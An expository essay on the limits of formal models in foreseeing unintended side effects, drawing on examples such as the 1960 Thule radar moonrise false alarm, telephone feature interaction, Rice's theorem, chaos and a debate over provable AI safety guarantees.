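# Whether formal models can foresee the unintended side effects of complex systems

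## Formal models and the side effects they can miss

A formal model represents part of the world mathematically, using a set of state variables, their starting values, and exact rules for how they change. Engineers, economists, ecologists and programmers build such models to work out what a system will do before they intervene in it. Yet a change to a fishery, a banking rule or a piece of software can have effects that nobody wanted or foresaw, and the people who made the change often had a model. People disagree about whether a better model would have helped them foresee these effects, and about how much of the world it would have to include.

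### Variables, rules and a starting point

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, mentions a computer that gives hospital patients their drugs. Its designers would have to model the patient, the drug, the rate of absorption and the balance between therapy and toxicity. A toy version fits on one line. Let x be the milligrams of drug in the patient's blood just after each hourly dose. Suppose the body clears half of what is there every hour and the machine then adds 10 mg:

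x(next hour) = 0.5 · x(now) + 10, with x = 0 before the first dose.

Simulating the model means running the rule forward, which gives 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on. A simulation covers only the hours someone computes, while a proof covers every hour. If x is below 20 now, half of it is below 10, and adding 10 leaves the total below 20. Since x starts below 20, it never reaches 20. Deriving a conclusion from a model means showing, by calculation or by proof, that it holds in every case the rules and the starting condition allow.

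The starting condition matters more than it seems to. The same rule applies to a patient who arrives with 60 mg already in the blood, but that patient is over the limit at once. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes a lift whose control program relies on the lift being at a floor with the motor off when the program starts. Jackson warns that developers easily make assumptions like this with no basis in reality.

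*Limiting Program Verification* presents a more general picture, which Ladkin drew from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. A world described by n independent propositions, each true or false, has 2ⁿ possible states and, over m time steps, 2ᵐⁿ logically possible histories. Three propositions over four steps give 4,096 histories. Causal rules exclude the histories that cannot happen. In this picture, a formal model amounts to a claim about which histories remain.

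A model is sound if it includes every history the real system can produce, even if it also includes some the system cannot. A model is exact if it includes every history the system can produce and no others.

Suppose the patients in the drug example differ, and the body clears between a quarter and a half of the drug each hour. A model that lets the fraction vary freely within that range is sound for every patient, provided the range is right, though it is exact for none of them. The earlier argument then gives a ceiling of 40 mg. If the toxic level is 50 mg, this proves the drug safe, even though the designers don't know how fast any particular patient clears it. If the toxic level is 30 mg, they have no proof of safety, although many patients would be in no danger. Models that are sound but not exact usually give false warnings of this kind.

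### Unintended and unforeseen

A side effect is a change that an intervention causes but that is not part of its aim. To say that an intervention causes a change is to compare what happens with the intervention to what would have happened without it. A modeler can make that comparison directly by running the model's rules twice, once with the intervention and once without.

A side effect can be unintended but foreseen, although people often use "unintended" and "unforeseen" interchangeably. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes drowsiness expects the drowsiness without intending it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton focused on unforeseen consequences in his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", and he cautioned against assuming that they must be bad.

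Merton also asked why people fail to foresee the side effects of their actions. Sometimes they are ignorant, or they are in error, often because they expect what worked last time to work again. Sometimes they want the intended result so badly that they consider nothing else, or they hold values that seem to them to require the action whatever follows. Sometimes a public prediction changes the behaviour it was about. A formal model ought to help most with people who consider only the result they want, because its rules can produce unwelcome results as readily as welcome ones. It helps least with public predictions, because publishing the forecast is itself an event in the system that the modeller has probably left out.

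This section covers unforeseen side effects, because an effect that everyone foresaw and somebody accepted is not a failure of the model. A model can miss unforeseen effects in three ways.

### Three ways to miss an effect

A side effect may be an underived effect, one that follows from the model but that nobody has derived. A designer who checks only that one 10 mg dose is safe misses the climb towards 20 mg, although the model implies it. Smith gives an example from programming. Someone wants a program that takes a number C and finds two numbers whose product is C, writes one, and proves that it does so. The program always returns 1 and C, so given 14 it returns 1 and 14. Anyone could have worked this out from the program text before running it. Finding underived effects takes more derivation, which may be easy or hopeless, depending on the size of the model.

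The model may instead include the right link but with the wrong strength. Suppose the designers assume that the patient clears half of the drug each hour, but the patient clears only a quarter. The level will then approach 40 mg instead of the predicted 20 mg, even though the designers' arithmetic and the form of their rule are correct.

A model can also omit a variable or link. For example, a second medicine may block the drug's clearance, or the drug may slowly damage the kidneys that remove it. The one-line model includes neither effect, so no calculation within it can predict them. Jackson describes a machine tool with one motor for lengthwise movement and another for crosswise movement. A developer who treats the two as independent can prove that any ordering of commands is harmless. But when both motors start together under full load, they overload the power supply, which the developer's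 description left out.

A missing link can always be described as a link of strength zero, so the distinction between omitting a link and getting its strength wrong is partly a matter of convention. The practical difference is still large, because modelers can remeasure a doubtful number or vary it to see what changes, but they can't do either with a variable they haven't thought of.

### What a proof about a system is a proof of

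"A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications", published in 2000 by Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, gives software engineers a compact way to state where omissions can go unnoticed. It condensed work that Jackson and Zave had begun around 1992. Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they began it because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better.

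The scheme separates three statements. The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true out in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its own boundary. The environment assumptions, W, describe how everything outside the machine behaves. The engineer's task is to show that W and S together entail R:

W ∧ S ⇒ R

For a set of traffic lights, let R be that vehicles from crossing roads are never in the junction together. Let S be that the lights never show green to both roads at once, and that every change includes five seconds of red in all directions. S alone does not guarantee R, because S describes only the lights, not the vehicles. The engineer also needs W: drivers stop at red, and any vehicle that entered on green clears the junction within five seconds. Jackson also uses a junction to show that the requirement concerns drivers and pedestrians, while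 the computer interacts directly only with light units, buttons and road sensors.

Given W, R follows and the proof is short. Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the cross-light went green. The model allowed for crossing time but had the wrong figure for a tractor. That was a wrong strength in W. A proof like the one above would still be valid, because it shows that R holds wherever W and S hold, and here W did not hold. Checking every line of the proof would not require observing any traffic, so it could miss this error.

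An engineer who cannot prove that the junction is safe may therefore be tempted to add assumptions to W until the proof goes through. In the extreme case, W could state that vehicles never collide, and R would then follow with any lights or none. If W contradicts itself, every requirement follows from it. So a proof is about as trustworthy as the reasons for believing W, and those reasons come from outside the proof.

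Jackson holds that any formal description of a physical environment is bound to be imperfect, for four reasons: its terms are fuzzy at the edges, continuous quantities have to be approximated, there is no limit to the phenomena that might affect whether a statement is true, and effects that are negligible individually may be critical in combination. The approximations can lead to wrong strengths. The unlimited list of phenomena leads to omissions, and it is the most troublesome of the four because it means nobody can certify that W is complete. Jackson concludes that about the physical world "logic can show only the presence of errors, never their absence". A verification tool can still help by identifying the assumptions a proof relied on, such as the independence of the two motors, so that someone can check them.

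### The moonrise at Thule

Smith wrote his essay for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and it opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who hurriedly conferred were sceptical because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising Moon.

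Smith bases his argument about the episode on a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and a model in between. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, but he says there is no comparable theory of how the model corresponds to the world. A "proof of correctness" covers only the left side of the diagram, because it shows that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. Smith would rather computer scientists called it "relative consistency". Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulation is also built from the model. Even if someone had written a formal specification for the 1960 system and proved that the program met it, there is no reason to think they would have considered the Moon.

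Of the three misses, this one was an omission. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, supports that reading. In Ray's summary, the Air Force's November 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. So the planners had thought about misleading echoes, but the Moon was not on their list. McManus (1996), a former technician at the site, likewise writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the designers had apparently not considered lunar echoes.

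The science needed to avoid this omission already existed, since American army engineers had bounced radar off the Moon in 1946. The effect could also be calculated in a few lines, but nobody had a reason to do so. According to Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, the system's development radar had to detect a target of one square metre at more than 4,800 km. The Moon is about 80 times as far away, and because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, the same target there would return an echo roughly 41 million times weaker. But the Moon's disc covers about 9.5 trillion square metres. Even if it returned only a hundredth of the signal that struck it, its echo would be some two thousand times stronger than the one the radar was built to detect.

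It is less clear why the echo was mistaken for missiles. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the reflections, returning after 2.6 seconds, looked on the screens exactly like those of much nearer objects. This is plausible, since a late echo can be mistaken for the echo of a more recent pulse. McManus instead remembers that the angles and speeds did not fit a real attack, but the number of returns overloaded the computer. The accounts also differ on who worked out the cause and when the alarm occurred. Stone and Banner date it to 6 September, but Smith's October date fits better with Ray, who says Thule reached its initial operational capability on 1 October. These differences don't affect the diagnosis, because in every account the design did not account for the Moon.

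The lasting fix was to change the radar's frequency every couple of seconds. A signal takes longer than that to reach the Moon and return, so lunar echoes arrived on a frequency the receiver was no longer using. As a side effect of this fix, McManus recalls, the receivers ran slightly out of tune and the monitoring lights routinely went from green to yellow.

Smith concludes that every model leaves things out and therefore does "violence" to its subject, and that no proof about a computer system can assure anyone that it will do what they intend. Ladkin replies that this goes too far, because a statement can leave things out and still be true. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not one mentions the pockets. And when the requirement is itself mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, one can prove that a program meets it, barring hardware faults.

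Ladkin has the stronger general argument. A sound model can omit many things, provided it allows for whatever they might do to the variables it includes. But he concedes that, for the missile-warning system, nobody may be able to establish exactly whether the system matches its users' intentions. Its designers left the Moon out of their description without allowing for its effects. They took a strong echo from over the horizon to be a missile, which was justified only if nothing else up there, including the Moon, could return one.

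## Emergence: effects that no single part shows

The Thule designers' description left out the Moon, but someone could have listed it as an object. Some side effects don't come from any single object. A traffic jam, for example, is a property of many cars together, and even a complete description of one car would not include it. A property is emergent if no part has it alone and it is hard to derive from descriptions of the parts. Many properties meet only the first condition. No single brick weighs as much as the wall, but anyone can find the wall's weight by adding up the weights of the bricks. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby calls systems "resultant" when their large-scale properties follow this easily from the small-scale ones.

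### Derivable, but only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau made "hard to derive" precise. In a system of many parts that change according to a rule, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions (the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and any chance events), but only by simulation. Simulation applies the rule one step at a time, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look. The level in the drug model is not weakly emergent, because the formula 20(1 − 0.5ⁿ) mg gives the level after n doses as quickly for the thousandth dose as for the third.

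Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions and throws off small moving patterns called gliders. Some patterns grow for ever, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether this one does except to run the rule. Running it shows that the growth stops after 1,103 steps.

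Strong emergence is a bolder idea. On the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's account, which Bedau criticises, a strongly emergent property directly influences a system's parts, in addition to the effects the parts have on one another. If such properties exist, a model that included every part and every rule for how the parts interact would still make wrong predictions. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also observes that its defenders keep citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old when he wrote, which suggests that scientists had found little use for the idea.

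*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) defines strong emergence as whatever no consistent chain of causes from the small scale can explain or predict. It argues that the burden of proof should shift to claims of weak emergence, since these amount to saying that the known mechanisms are enough. This is fair for any single unexplained phenomenon, but failure to find an explanation is poor evidence that none exists. Chemists had good theories of chemical behaviour before quantum mechanics explained why they worked, and the explanation did not change how the chemicals behaved.

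Rushby argues that whether a property is emergent depends on the theory one has. A model in which each car drives at its preferred speed contains no jams. Jams appear once the model includes the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake. Properties are called resultant rather than emergent once someone learns to explain them, so Rushby concludes that weak emergence merely reflects ignorance.

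Bedau had already rejected this reading. His definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and he says that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological*, likewise holds that whether a process has a shorter description than its own simulation does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities. They are right that whether such a shortcut exists is a fact about the process, but people usually call something emergent without having established that fact. Bedau says only that "as far as anyone knows" the R pentomino has to be run. The difference matters in practice because study can reduce ignorance, but a modeller can only simulate a system that has no shortcut.

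### Correct components, faulty system

Rushby is interested in failures that nobody predicted from the components, their interactions or the design. He suspects that the word "emergence" adds more appeal than substance here, and he attributes the failures to various kinds of ignorance. They are worth studying separately because they can occur even when every component is correct.

Some systems fail because engineers overlooked a requirement. They verified the components, assembled them, and verified that the assembled design had properties P, Q and R, but the system also needed a property S. Had anyone tried to verify S, they would have found the fault. Rushby calls these unanticipated requirements, and suggests that engineers overlook them partly because stating S may take terms that aren't used to describe the components. For example, a car maker wants no collisions, but "collision" has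 no meaning in a description of the brakes, the steering or the accelerator.

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a very small example. Two software agents start in two rooms joined by a single doorway, and each has a target in the other's room. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so its best plan is the shortest path. Because both agents start at the same distance from the door, they arrive together, block each other, and never get through. This happened both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that learned them separately by trial and error. Each route would have been correct for an agent alone in the building. The deadlock requires two agents, and neither agent's specification mentioned a second one. A designer would have seen the problem immediately by running the two together,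 but would first have had to think of doing so.

In other cases the engineers do have the right requirement, and they have even proved it, but for too small a group of components. Write A ∥ B for A and B running together, and ⊢ for "provably has the property". Rushby's pattern, which he calls unanticipated interactions, is

A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q, but A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P.

The proof of P relied on an unwritten premise that nothing else acts on A or B. Adding C makes that premise false, so P can fail even though in ordinary logic an extra premise never destroys a conclusion. Rushby's other name for the pattern, "overlooked assumptions", is therefore more exact. In the scheme of requirement, specification and environment assumptions, C belongs to the environment of A and B, and W left it out. Rushby gives this as the reason the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

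### Two features and one busy line

Telephone engineers saw this pattern so often that they named it "feature interaction". *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines the term as any way in which one feature modifies or influences another in defining what the whole system does.

Let A be the basic telephone service, B call waiting, and C call forwarding on busy. Call waiting should deliver P: if someone rings while the subscriber is talking, the subscriber hears a tone and can switch to the new caller. Call forwarding should deliver Q: in the same situation, the new call goes straight to another number. Each feature works when it is the only one added to the basic service. Suppose Alice subscribes to both, and Carol rings while Alice is talking to Bob. The basic service produces a single event, "busy", and both features respond to it. Cisco's manuals for a real switch show the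 same arrangement. In *System Description Release 4.4* (2007), an event named T_BUSY triggers call forwarding on busy, and in *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011), it also triggers call waiting with caller identification.

Carol's call cannot both wait at Alice's phone and go straight to another number. Zave describes a common solution in which every feature has a condition, an action and a priority, and the system carries out only the highest-priority action whose condition holds. If forwarding has priority, Alice never hears the tone, so P is false even though nobody has changed the call-waiting code and it contains no mistake. Call waiting is described as operating "when the line is busy", but in the combined system it operates only "when the line is busy and forwarding is off". If the priorities are reversed, P is true but Q is false.

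Engineers can settle such a conflict once they have seen it. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, a manual for mobile networks, requires diversion on busy to run after call waiting, which may itself return a busy response. This order is sensible, but forwarding now delivers something weaker than the original Q. It also settles only this one conflict. Automatic callback also depends on a busy line, and *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) notes that a caller cannot invoke it if the busy party has call waiting, unless somebody is already waiting. *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* (Lennox and Schulzrinne, 2000) proposed letting users program "what to do when the phone is busy" instead of choosing features by name. Anyone writing those instructions has to decide between the tone and the other number, and so faces the conflict before a call arrives.

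Zave stresses that some feature interactions are helpful, so forbidding them all would be a mistake. If Bob's directory lists Alice's number under her name, his phone should show "Alice" when she rings, which requires two features to work on the same call.

Once both features are in one model, the contradiction takes two lines to derive and needs no simulation, so Bedau would not count it as emergent. The engineers had difficulty because their proofs were about smaller models.

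### Programs that no general method can check

If a model includes every part, rule and connection in a system, the only effects people can still miss are those that follow from the model but that nobody has worked out yet. Mathematicians have shown that no general method can find all of them.

The best-known result is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, that is, on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

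The proof for the drug machine assumes a checker that can tell, for every possible control program, whether it ever orders more than 50 mg. For any program M and input i, we can write a control program that ignores the patient, runs M on i and orders 60 mg if M ever finishes. This program orders an overdose exactly when M finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the obstacle through an adversary, a program that contains a copy of the checker, applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

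Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for any program whatever, but the designers of a drug pump can choose which program controls it. If the last line of that program replaces every order above 10 mg with 10 mg, the program never orders more than 10 mg, whatever the rest of it does. Anyone can confirm this by reading the last line. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text.

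Melo and colleagues generalise this reply. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems that all have the property, without a universal checker. They also describe a filter that works on any program guaranteed to finish. The filter applies a judging function to each output and replaces any output that fails with a safe default.

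Their reply has limits, some of which they state. Somebody has to write the judging function. Checking every input of L bits takes 2ᴸ runs, which is possible in principle but soon becomes impractical as L grows. And a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when the program runs in a loop. In the drug machine, a filter that judges one dose at a time would miss the build-up in the blood. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the loop to stop after a fixed number of steps, so that its whole run can be checked.

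Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes only one fixed system checkable at a time. A system that rewrites its own code would need a guarantee covering whichever version came next, and no algorithm can provide that for all possible rewritings. The objection is sound if the goal is to check every possible successor, but weaker if the system adopts a new version only when it comes with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita rightly says that such restrictions sacrifice generality, but the theorems do not show how much generality a useful system needs.

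### Faster than the system itself

Rice's theorem does not prevent one from finding a model's state at a definite moment, such as after a million steps, by running the model that far. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its later state is substantially quicker than running every step, and he suggested that such processes are common in nature. Some foresight is still possible for these processes, because a computer may run through a million steps of traffic long before the cars do. However, they have no formula like the one that gives the drug level for every future hour at once.

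Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that people rarely want every detail. They worked with the simplest cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. They accepted a rule only if running the original system and then coarsening the result gave exactly the same answer as coarsening the starting row and then running the new rule. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256.

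Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but some of its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without simulating that detail. Each group of three cells can be treated as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black. Viewed every three steps, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Every black region therefore loses one coarse cell from each end at each coarse step. A region 11 coarse cells wide, with white on both sides, shrinks to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 and is gone at the sixth coarse step, which is the eighteenth step of the original rule.

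Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* uses the same method to recover traffic jams. Under rule 184, a black cell represents a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty and otherwise stays put. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a coarse model with three values, which correspond roughly to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. The coarse model therefore represents jams directly, even though a jam is not a property of any single car.

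These results are limited evidence about irreducible systems, though. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and the simple prediction that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it was trivial: the pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear only in the starting row. Coarse-graining makes some questions easy to answer, but whether a feared side effect will occur may not be one of them.

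### Averages that nobody can compute

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) showed in *More Really is Different* that even a question as coarse as a system's average can be impossible to answer by computation. They studied the Ising lattice, a grid of "spins", each 0 or 1, in which only neighbours interact. Physicists first used it to model magnets. An energy function assigns a number to every arrangement of the spins, and the ground state is an arrangement with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues considered infinite lattices that repeat a single finite block, so a short description covers the entire system.

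They then designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement makes the output spins the correct logical function of the input spins. Fitted together, these blocks reproduce a cellular automaton, with each successive row of blocks holding its state at the next time step, without end. An external field along the first edge sets the starting state. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the ground state can be a complete record of any computation.

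Gu and colleagues added "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 1s or with 0s according to the bit they receive, to make the outcome visible at a large scale. The magnetisation, the proportion of spins in state 1, then depends on the result of the computation. No algorithm can work out the magnetisation of every such lattice from its block, because it would then answer questions that no algorithm can answer. So for some lattice, no proof of the correct value exists, even though the description of the parts is complete.

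*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* interprets a decidability study of the Ising model as showing that some large-scale features cannot be explained by any small-scale model. If this is meant to support strong emergence in O'Connor's sense, the claim is too strong. In the construction of Gu and colleagues, the energy function still determines which arrangements are ground states, and the lattice as a whole exerts no additional force on any spin, but there is no general method for deriving the large-scale features from the small-scale model.

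Gu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real systems are finite, and that most scientists would agree the behaviour of a finite system is computable. They answer that physicists already rely on infinite idealisations, with phase transitions as the standard example. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) confirms that, strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition, but explains why the idealisation works. As the number of sites grows, the magnetisation of a finite lattice changes more and more steeply, until it is hard to tell from the jump in the infinite one. The undecidability result has no such link to finite cases. For a lattice of a given size, one can always find the answer by trying every arrangement, although the number of arrangements soon becomes absurdly large. Gu and colleagues also concede that many periodic Ising systems are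 soluble. Their theorem rules out a general method for deriving the behaviour of the whole from its parts, but does not establish how often an engineer would need one.

### A perfect rule and an imperfect measurement

Chaos can defeat a forecaster with a single variable and a rule that fits on one line. In a standard toy model from ecology, x is an insect population as a fraction of the most its habitat could ever hold, and

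x(next year) = 4 · x(now) · (1 − x(now)).

Suppose that this rule is exactly right. Two populations that start almost equal still drift apart, and on average the gap between them doubles every year until it is about as large as the populations themselves. Mathematicians write the average growth rate of such a gap as λ, the Lyapunov exponent, which here is ln 2, or about 0.693 per year. A measurement error δ at the start grows to about δ · e^(λt) after t years. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful until

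T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is 0.1, a census accurate to one part in a million gives T = ln(100,000)/0.693, or about 17 years. A census a thousand times more accurate gives about 27 years, and one a million times more accurate gives about 37. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds only about ten years because T depends on the logarithm of the precision. Forecasting a thousand years ahead would require knowing the starting population to more than 300 decimal places.

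Chaos also complicates the definition of a side effect as a difference between two runs of a model. If an intervention changes the insect population by a billionth, then after about 27 years the sequence of good and bad years will be completely different. The intervention caused the difference, but nobody could have predicted which years it would make worse.

Again, coarser questions may have answers. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the office is still easy to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system with two attractors, which are regions of possible states that the system can settle into and then move around in. A coarse model can predict which attractor the system will settle into, but not the path it will take there. In the insect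 model, the long-run average is one half from almost any starting point, so a forecaster can estimate how a new pesticide would shift the average without predicting any single year.

Some guarantees do not require a forecast. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) lies between 0 and 1/4, so the next value, 4x(1 − x), also lies between 0 and 1, as does every value after it. Even with the best possible census, a modeller cannot predict the population in year 100, but can prove that it will not exceed what the habitat can hold.

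## The argument that foresight requires modelling the whole system

The proof that the insects never outgrow their habitat assumes that none arrive from elsewhere. A swarm that blew in on the wind could overfill the habitat in an afternoon. The modeller could add migration to the rule, but the new model would still leave out the weather that carries the swarm, and adding the weather would leave out something else. Some people conclude that only a model of the whole world could support a guarantee, and that guarantees are therefore impossible. In full, the argument runs:

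1. Any part of the world that a model omits may interact with a part that it includes.
2. A single interaction of this kind can overturn the model's conclusion.
3. Nothing inside the model shows that its omissions are harmless.
4. So a guarantee requires a model of everything.
5. No modeller inside the world can hold a model of everything.
6. So there are no guarantees.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the modeller wants an exact prediction, a guarantee or a bet worth making. An exact prediction gets every value right at every moment. A guarantee means that a stated property holds in every case. A bet worth making only has to be better than the alternatives, given what the modeller knows. Several of the argument's steps are true for exact prediction but false for the other two aims.

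### Dickson's case against guarantees

Andrew Dickson made a version of this argument in 2024 against researchers, among them Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who hope to prove that AI systems and the machines around them are safe. He accepts that people can prove things about software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to check that its software would not fail because of faults in its code. Their result did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software.

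Three of the limitations that Dickson lists concern the model. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules that a proof could use, so a proof covers at best a rough approximation of the world over a short period. Even with complete rules, the systems people worry about are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a complete model, nobody could measure the starting state it would need. A team at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

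These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could predict exactly what a new virus would do to a particular person. They count against guarantees only if a guarantee has to come from a detailed simulation. Omohundro replied that it does not, and gave the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant. If the spring has stiffness k and the weight starts with energy E, the spring can never stretch more than √(2E/k) from its resting position, and we can work out this limit without calculating where the weight will be at any moment. With k = 200 newtons per metre and E = 1 joule, the limit is 10 cm.

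A critic in the same exchange answered that brains and similar systems are unlikely to obey such neat laws. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought designers could still constrain them and prove that the constraints hold.

### Which omissions matter

The spring model leaves out friction, but the 10 cm limit still holds because friction only removes energy. The model also leaves out the possibility of a child pushing the weight, which could move it past the limit. Predicting the weight's exact position would require including both. So whether a single omission can overturn a conclusion, as in step 2, depends on the conclusion.

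Step 1 is that any omitted part may interact with an included one. For exact prediction, even tiny, distant influences can matter. The mathematician Émile Borel estimated that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre on a star as distant as Sirius would disturb the molecules of a gas on Earth enough to ruin any forecast of their individual paths within a fraction of a second. But most conclusions hold despite small disturbances, and modellers can often show that an influence is small. For example, chemists who calculate the freezing point of water can safely ignore the gravity between its molecules, because it is roughly 10³² times weaker than the hydrogen bonds that hold them together.

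An estimate like this covers only an influence that somebody has thought of. The Moon's echo at Thule would also have been easy to estimate, and doing so would have shown that it mattered. Showing that no unlisted influence matters is much harder, so the argument has force even against people who accept that most omissions are harmless.

In 2022, Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that people cannot understand a complex system by analysing its parts and combining the results, because this assumes that separating the parts does not distort them. They said that feedback and nonlinear interactions make the assumption false, and that even studying every pair of parts is not enough. One reader objected that they were treating all analysis by parts as linear, as though the analyst could only add the parts up. Epidemic models are a counterexample, because they combine their parts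 nonlinearly.

In the simplest epidemic model, new infections are proportional to s, the fraction of people who can still catch the disease, times i, the fraction who have it. Suppose each case would infect two others if everyone were susceptible. When only a fraction s remain susceptible, each case infects 2s others, so the epidemic starts to shrink once s falls below one half. The model produces this result from three groups of people (susceptible, infected and recovered) and a nonlinear rule for how they affect one another.

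The objection defeats the general claim, because analysis by parts can work on a nonlinear system if the analyst includes the interactions. But the product s · i assumes that people mix evenly and don't stay at home when they hear about the epidemic, and someone has to know enough about people to judge whether that is reasonable. The reader also conceded that methods like these may give only statistical results, and that absolute certainty is available only in logic and pure mathematics. Statistical results are often enough for a good estimate of when an epidemic will peak, but they do not guarantee the date.

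### Why a complete model would not help

The strongest premise is step 3, that nothing inside a model shows that what the model leaves out is harmless. It is true for all three aims, and Smith and Jackson found the same for proofs of software. But it does not support the inference to step 4.

Even a model of everything would contain no proof that it was complete, since a model with one part missing could look the same to its owner. The owner would need evidence from outside the model, such as a long record of correct predictions. But outside evidence can also be used to defend a small model. An engineer can measure how much vibration reaches a machine, seal the machine in a case, or, like Omohundro, appeal to a law that limits what any influence could do. A sound over-approximation, which allows for whatever the omitted parts might do, also avoids the need to model them. So step 3 shows that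 a guarantee about the physical world needs outside evidence, but not that it needs a larger model.

Step 4 is nearly right about one kind of guarantee, that a program never harms anything, anywhere. This is much harder to prove than a narrow guarantee, such as that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, which a programmer may be able to prove. As another participant in the debate with Dickson pointed out, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the server and everything else the program could reach. The programmer could instead cut the program off from the world, but then it would be of little use.

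A model of a drug pump and the patient may be enough to prove a stated property, such as that the drug level stays below 50 mg. But no proof about a few chosen variables can establish that the pump has no harmful side effects, because that claim also covers harms nobody has listed.

### What Ashby's law counts

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, can seem to support step 4 mathematically. The older is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in.

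Suppose that draughts cool a hospital ward by anything from 0 to 8 degrees, in whole degrees, so that there are nine possible disturbances. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. If someone chooses the best setting each time, the ward always ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too cold. Three outcomes remain, and Ashby's law implies that no way of choosing among three settings could leave fewer:

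number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The proof is by counting. At any one setting, different draughts produce different temperatures. So if only two temperatures were possible, each setting could handle at most two draughts, and three settings could handle at most six of the nine.

Keeping the ward's temperature exactly constant would take nine settings, but three are enough to guarantee that it is never more than 2 degrees too cold. The law is about how many responses a regulator needs. To choose well among them, the regulator needs information about the draughts, but it does not need a model of the weather that causes them. Things that have no effect on the temperature do not change the number of responses needed, so the law gives no reason to model the whole world.

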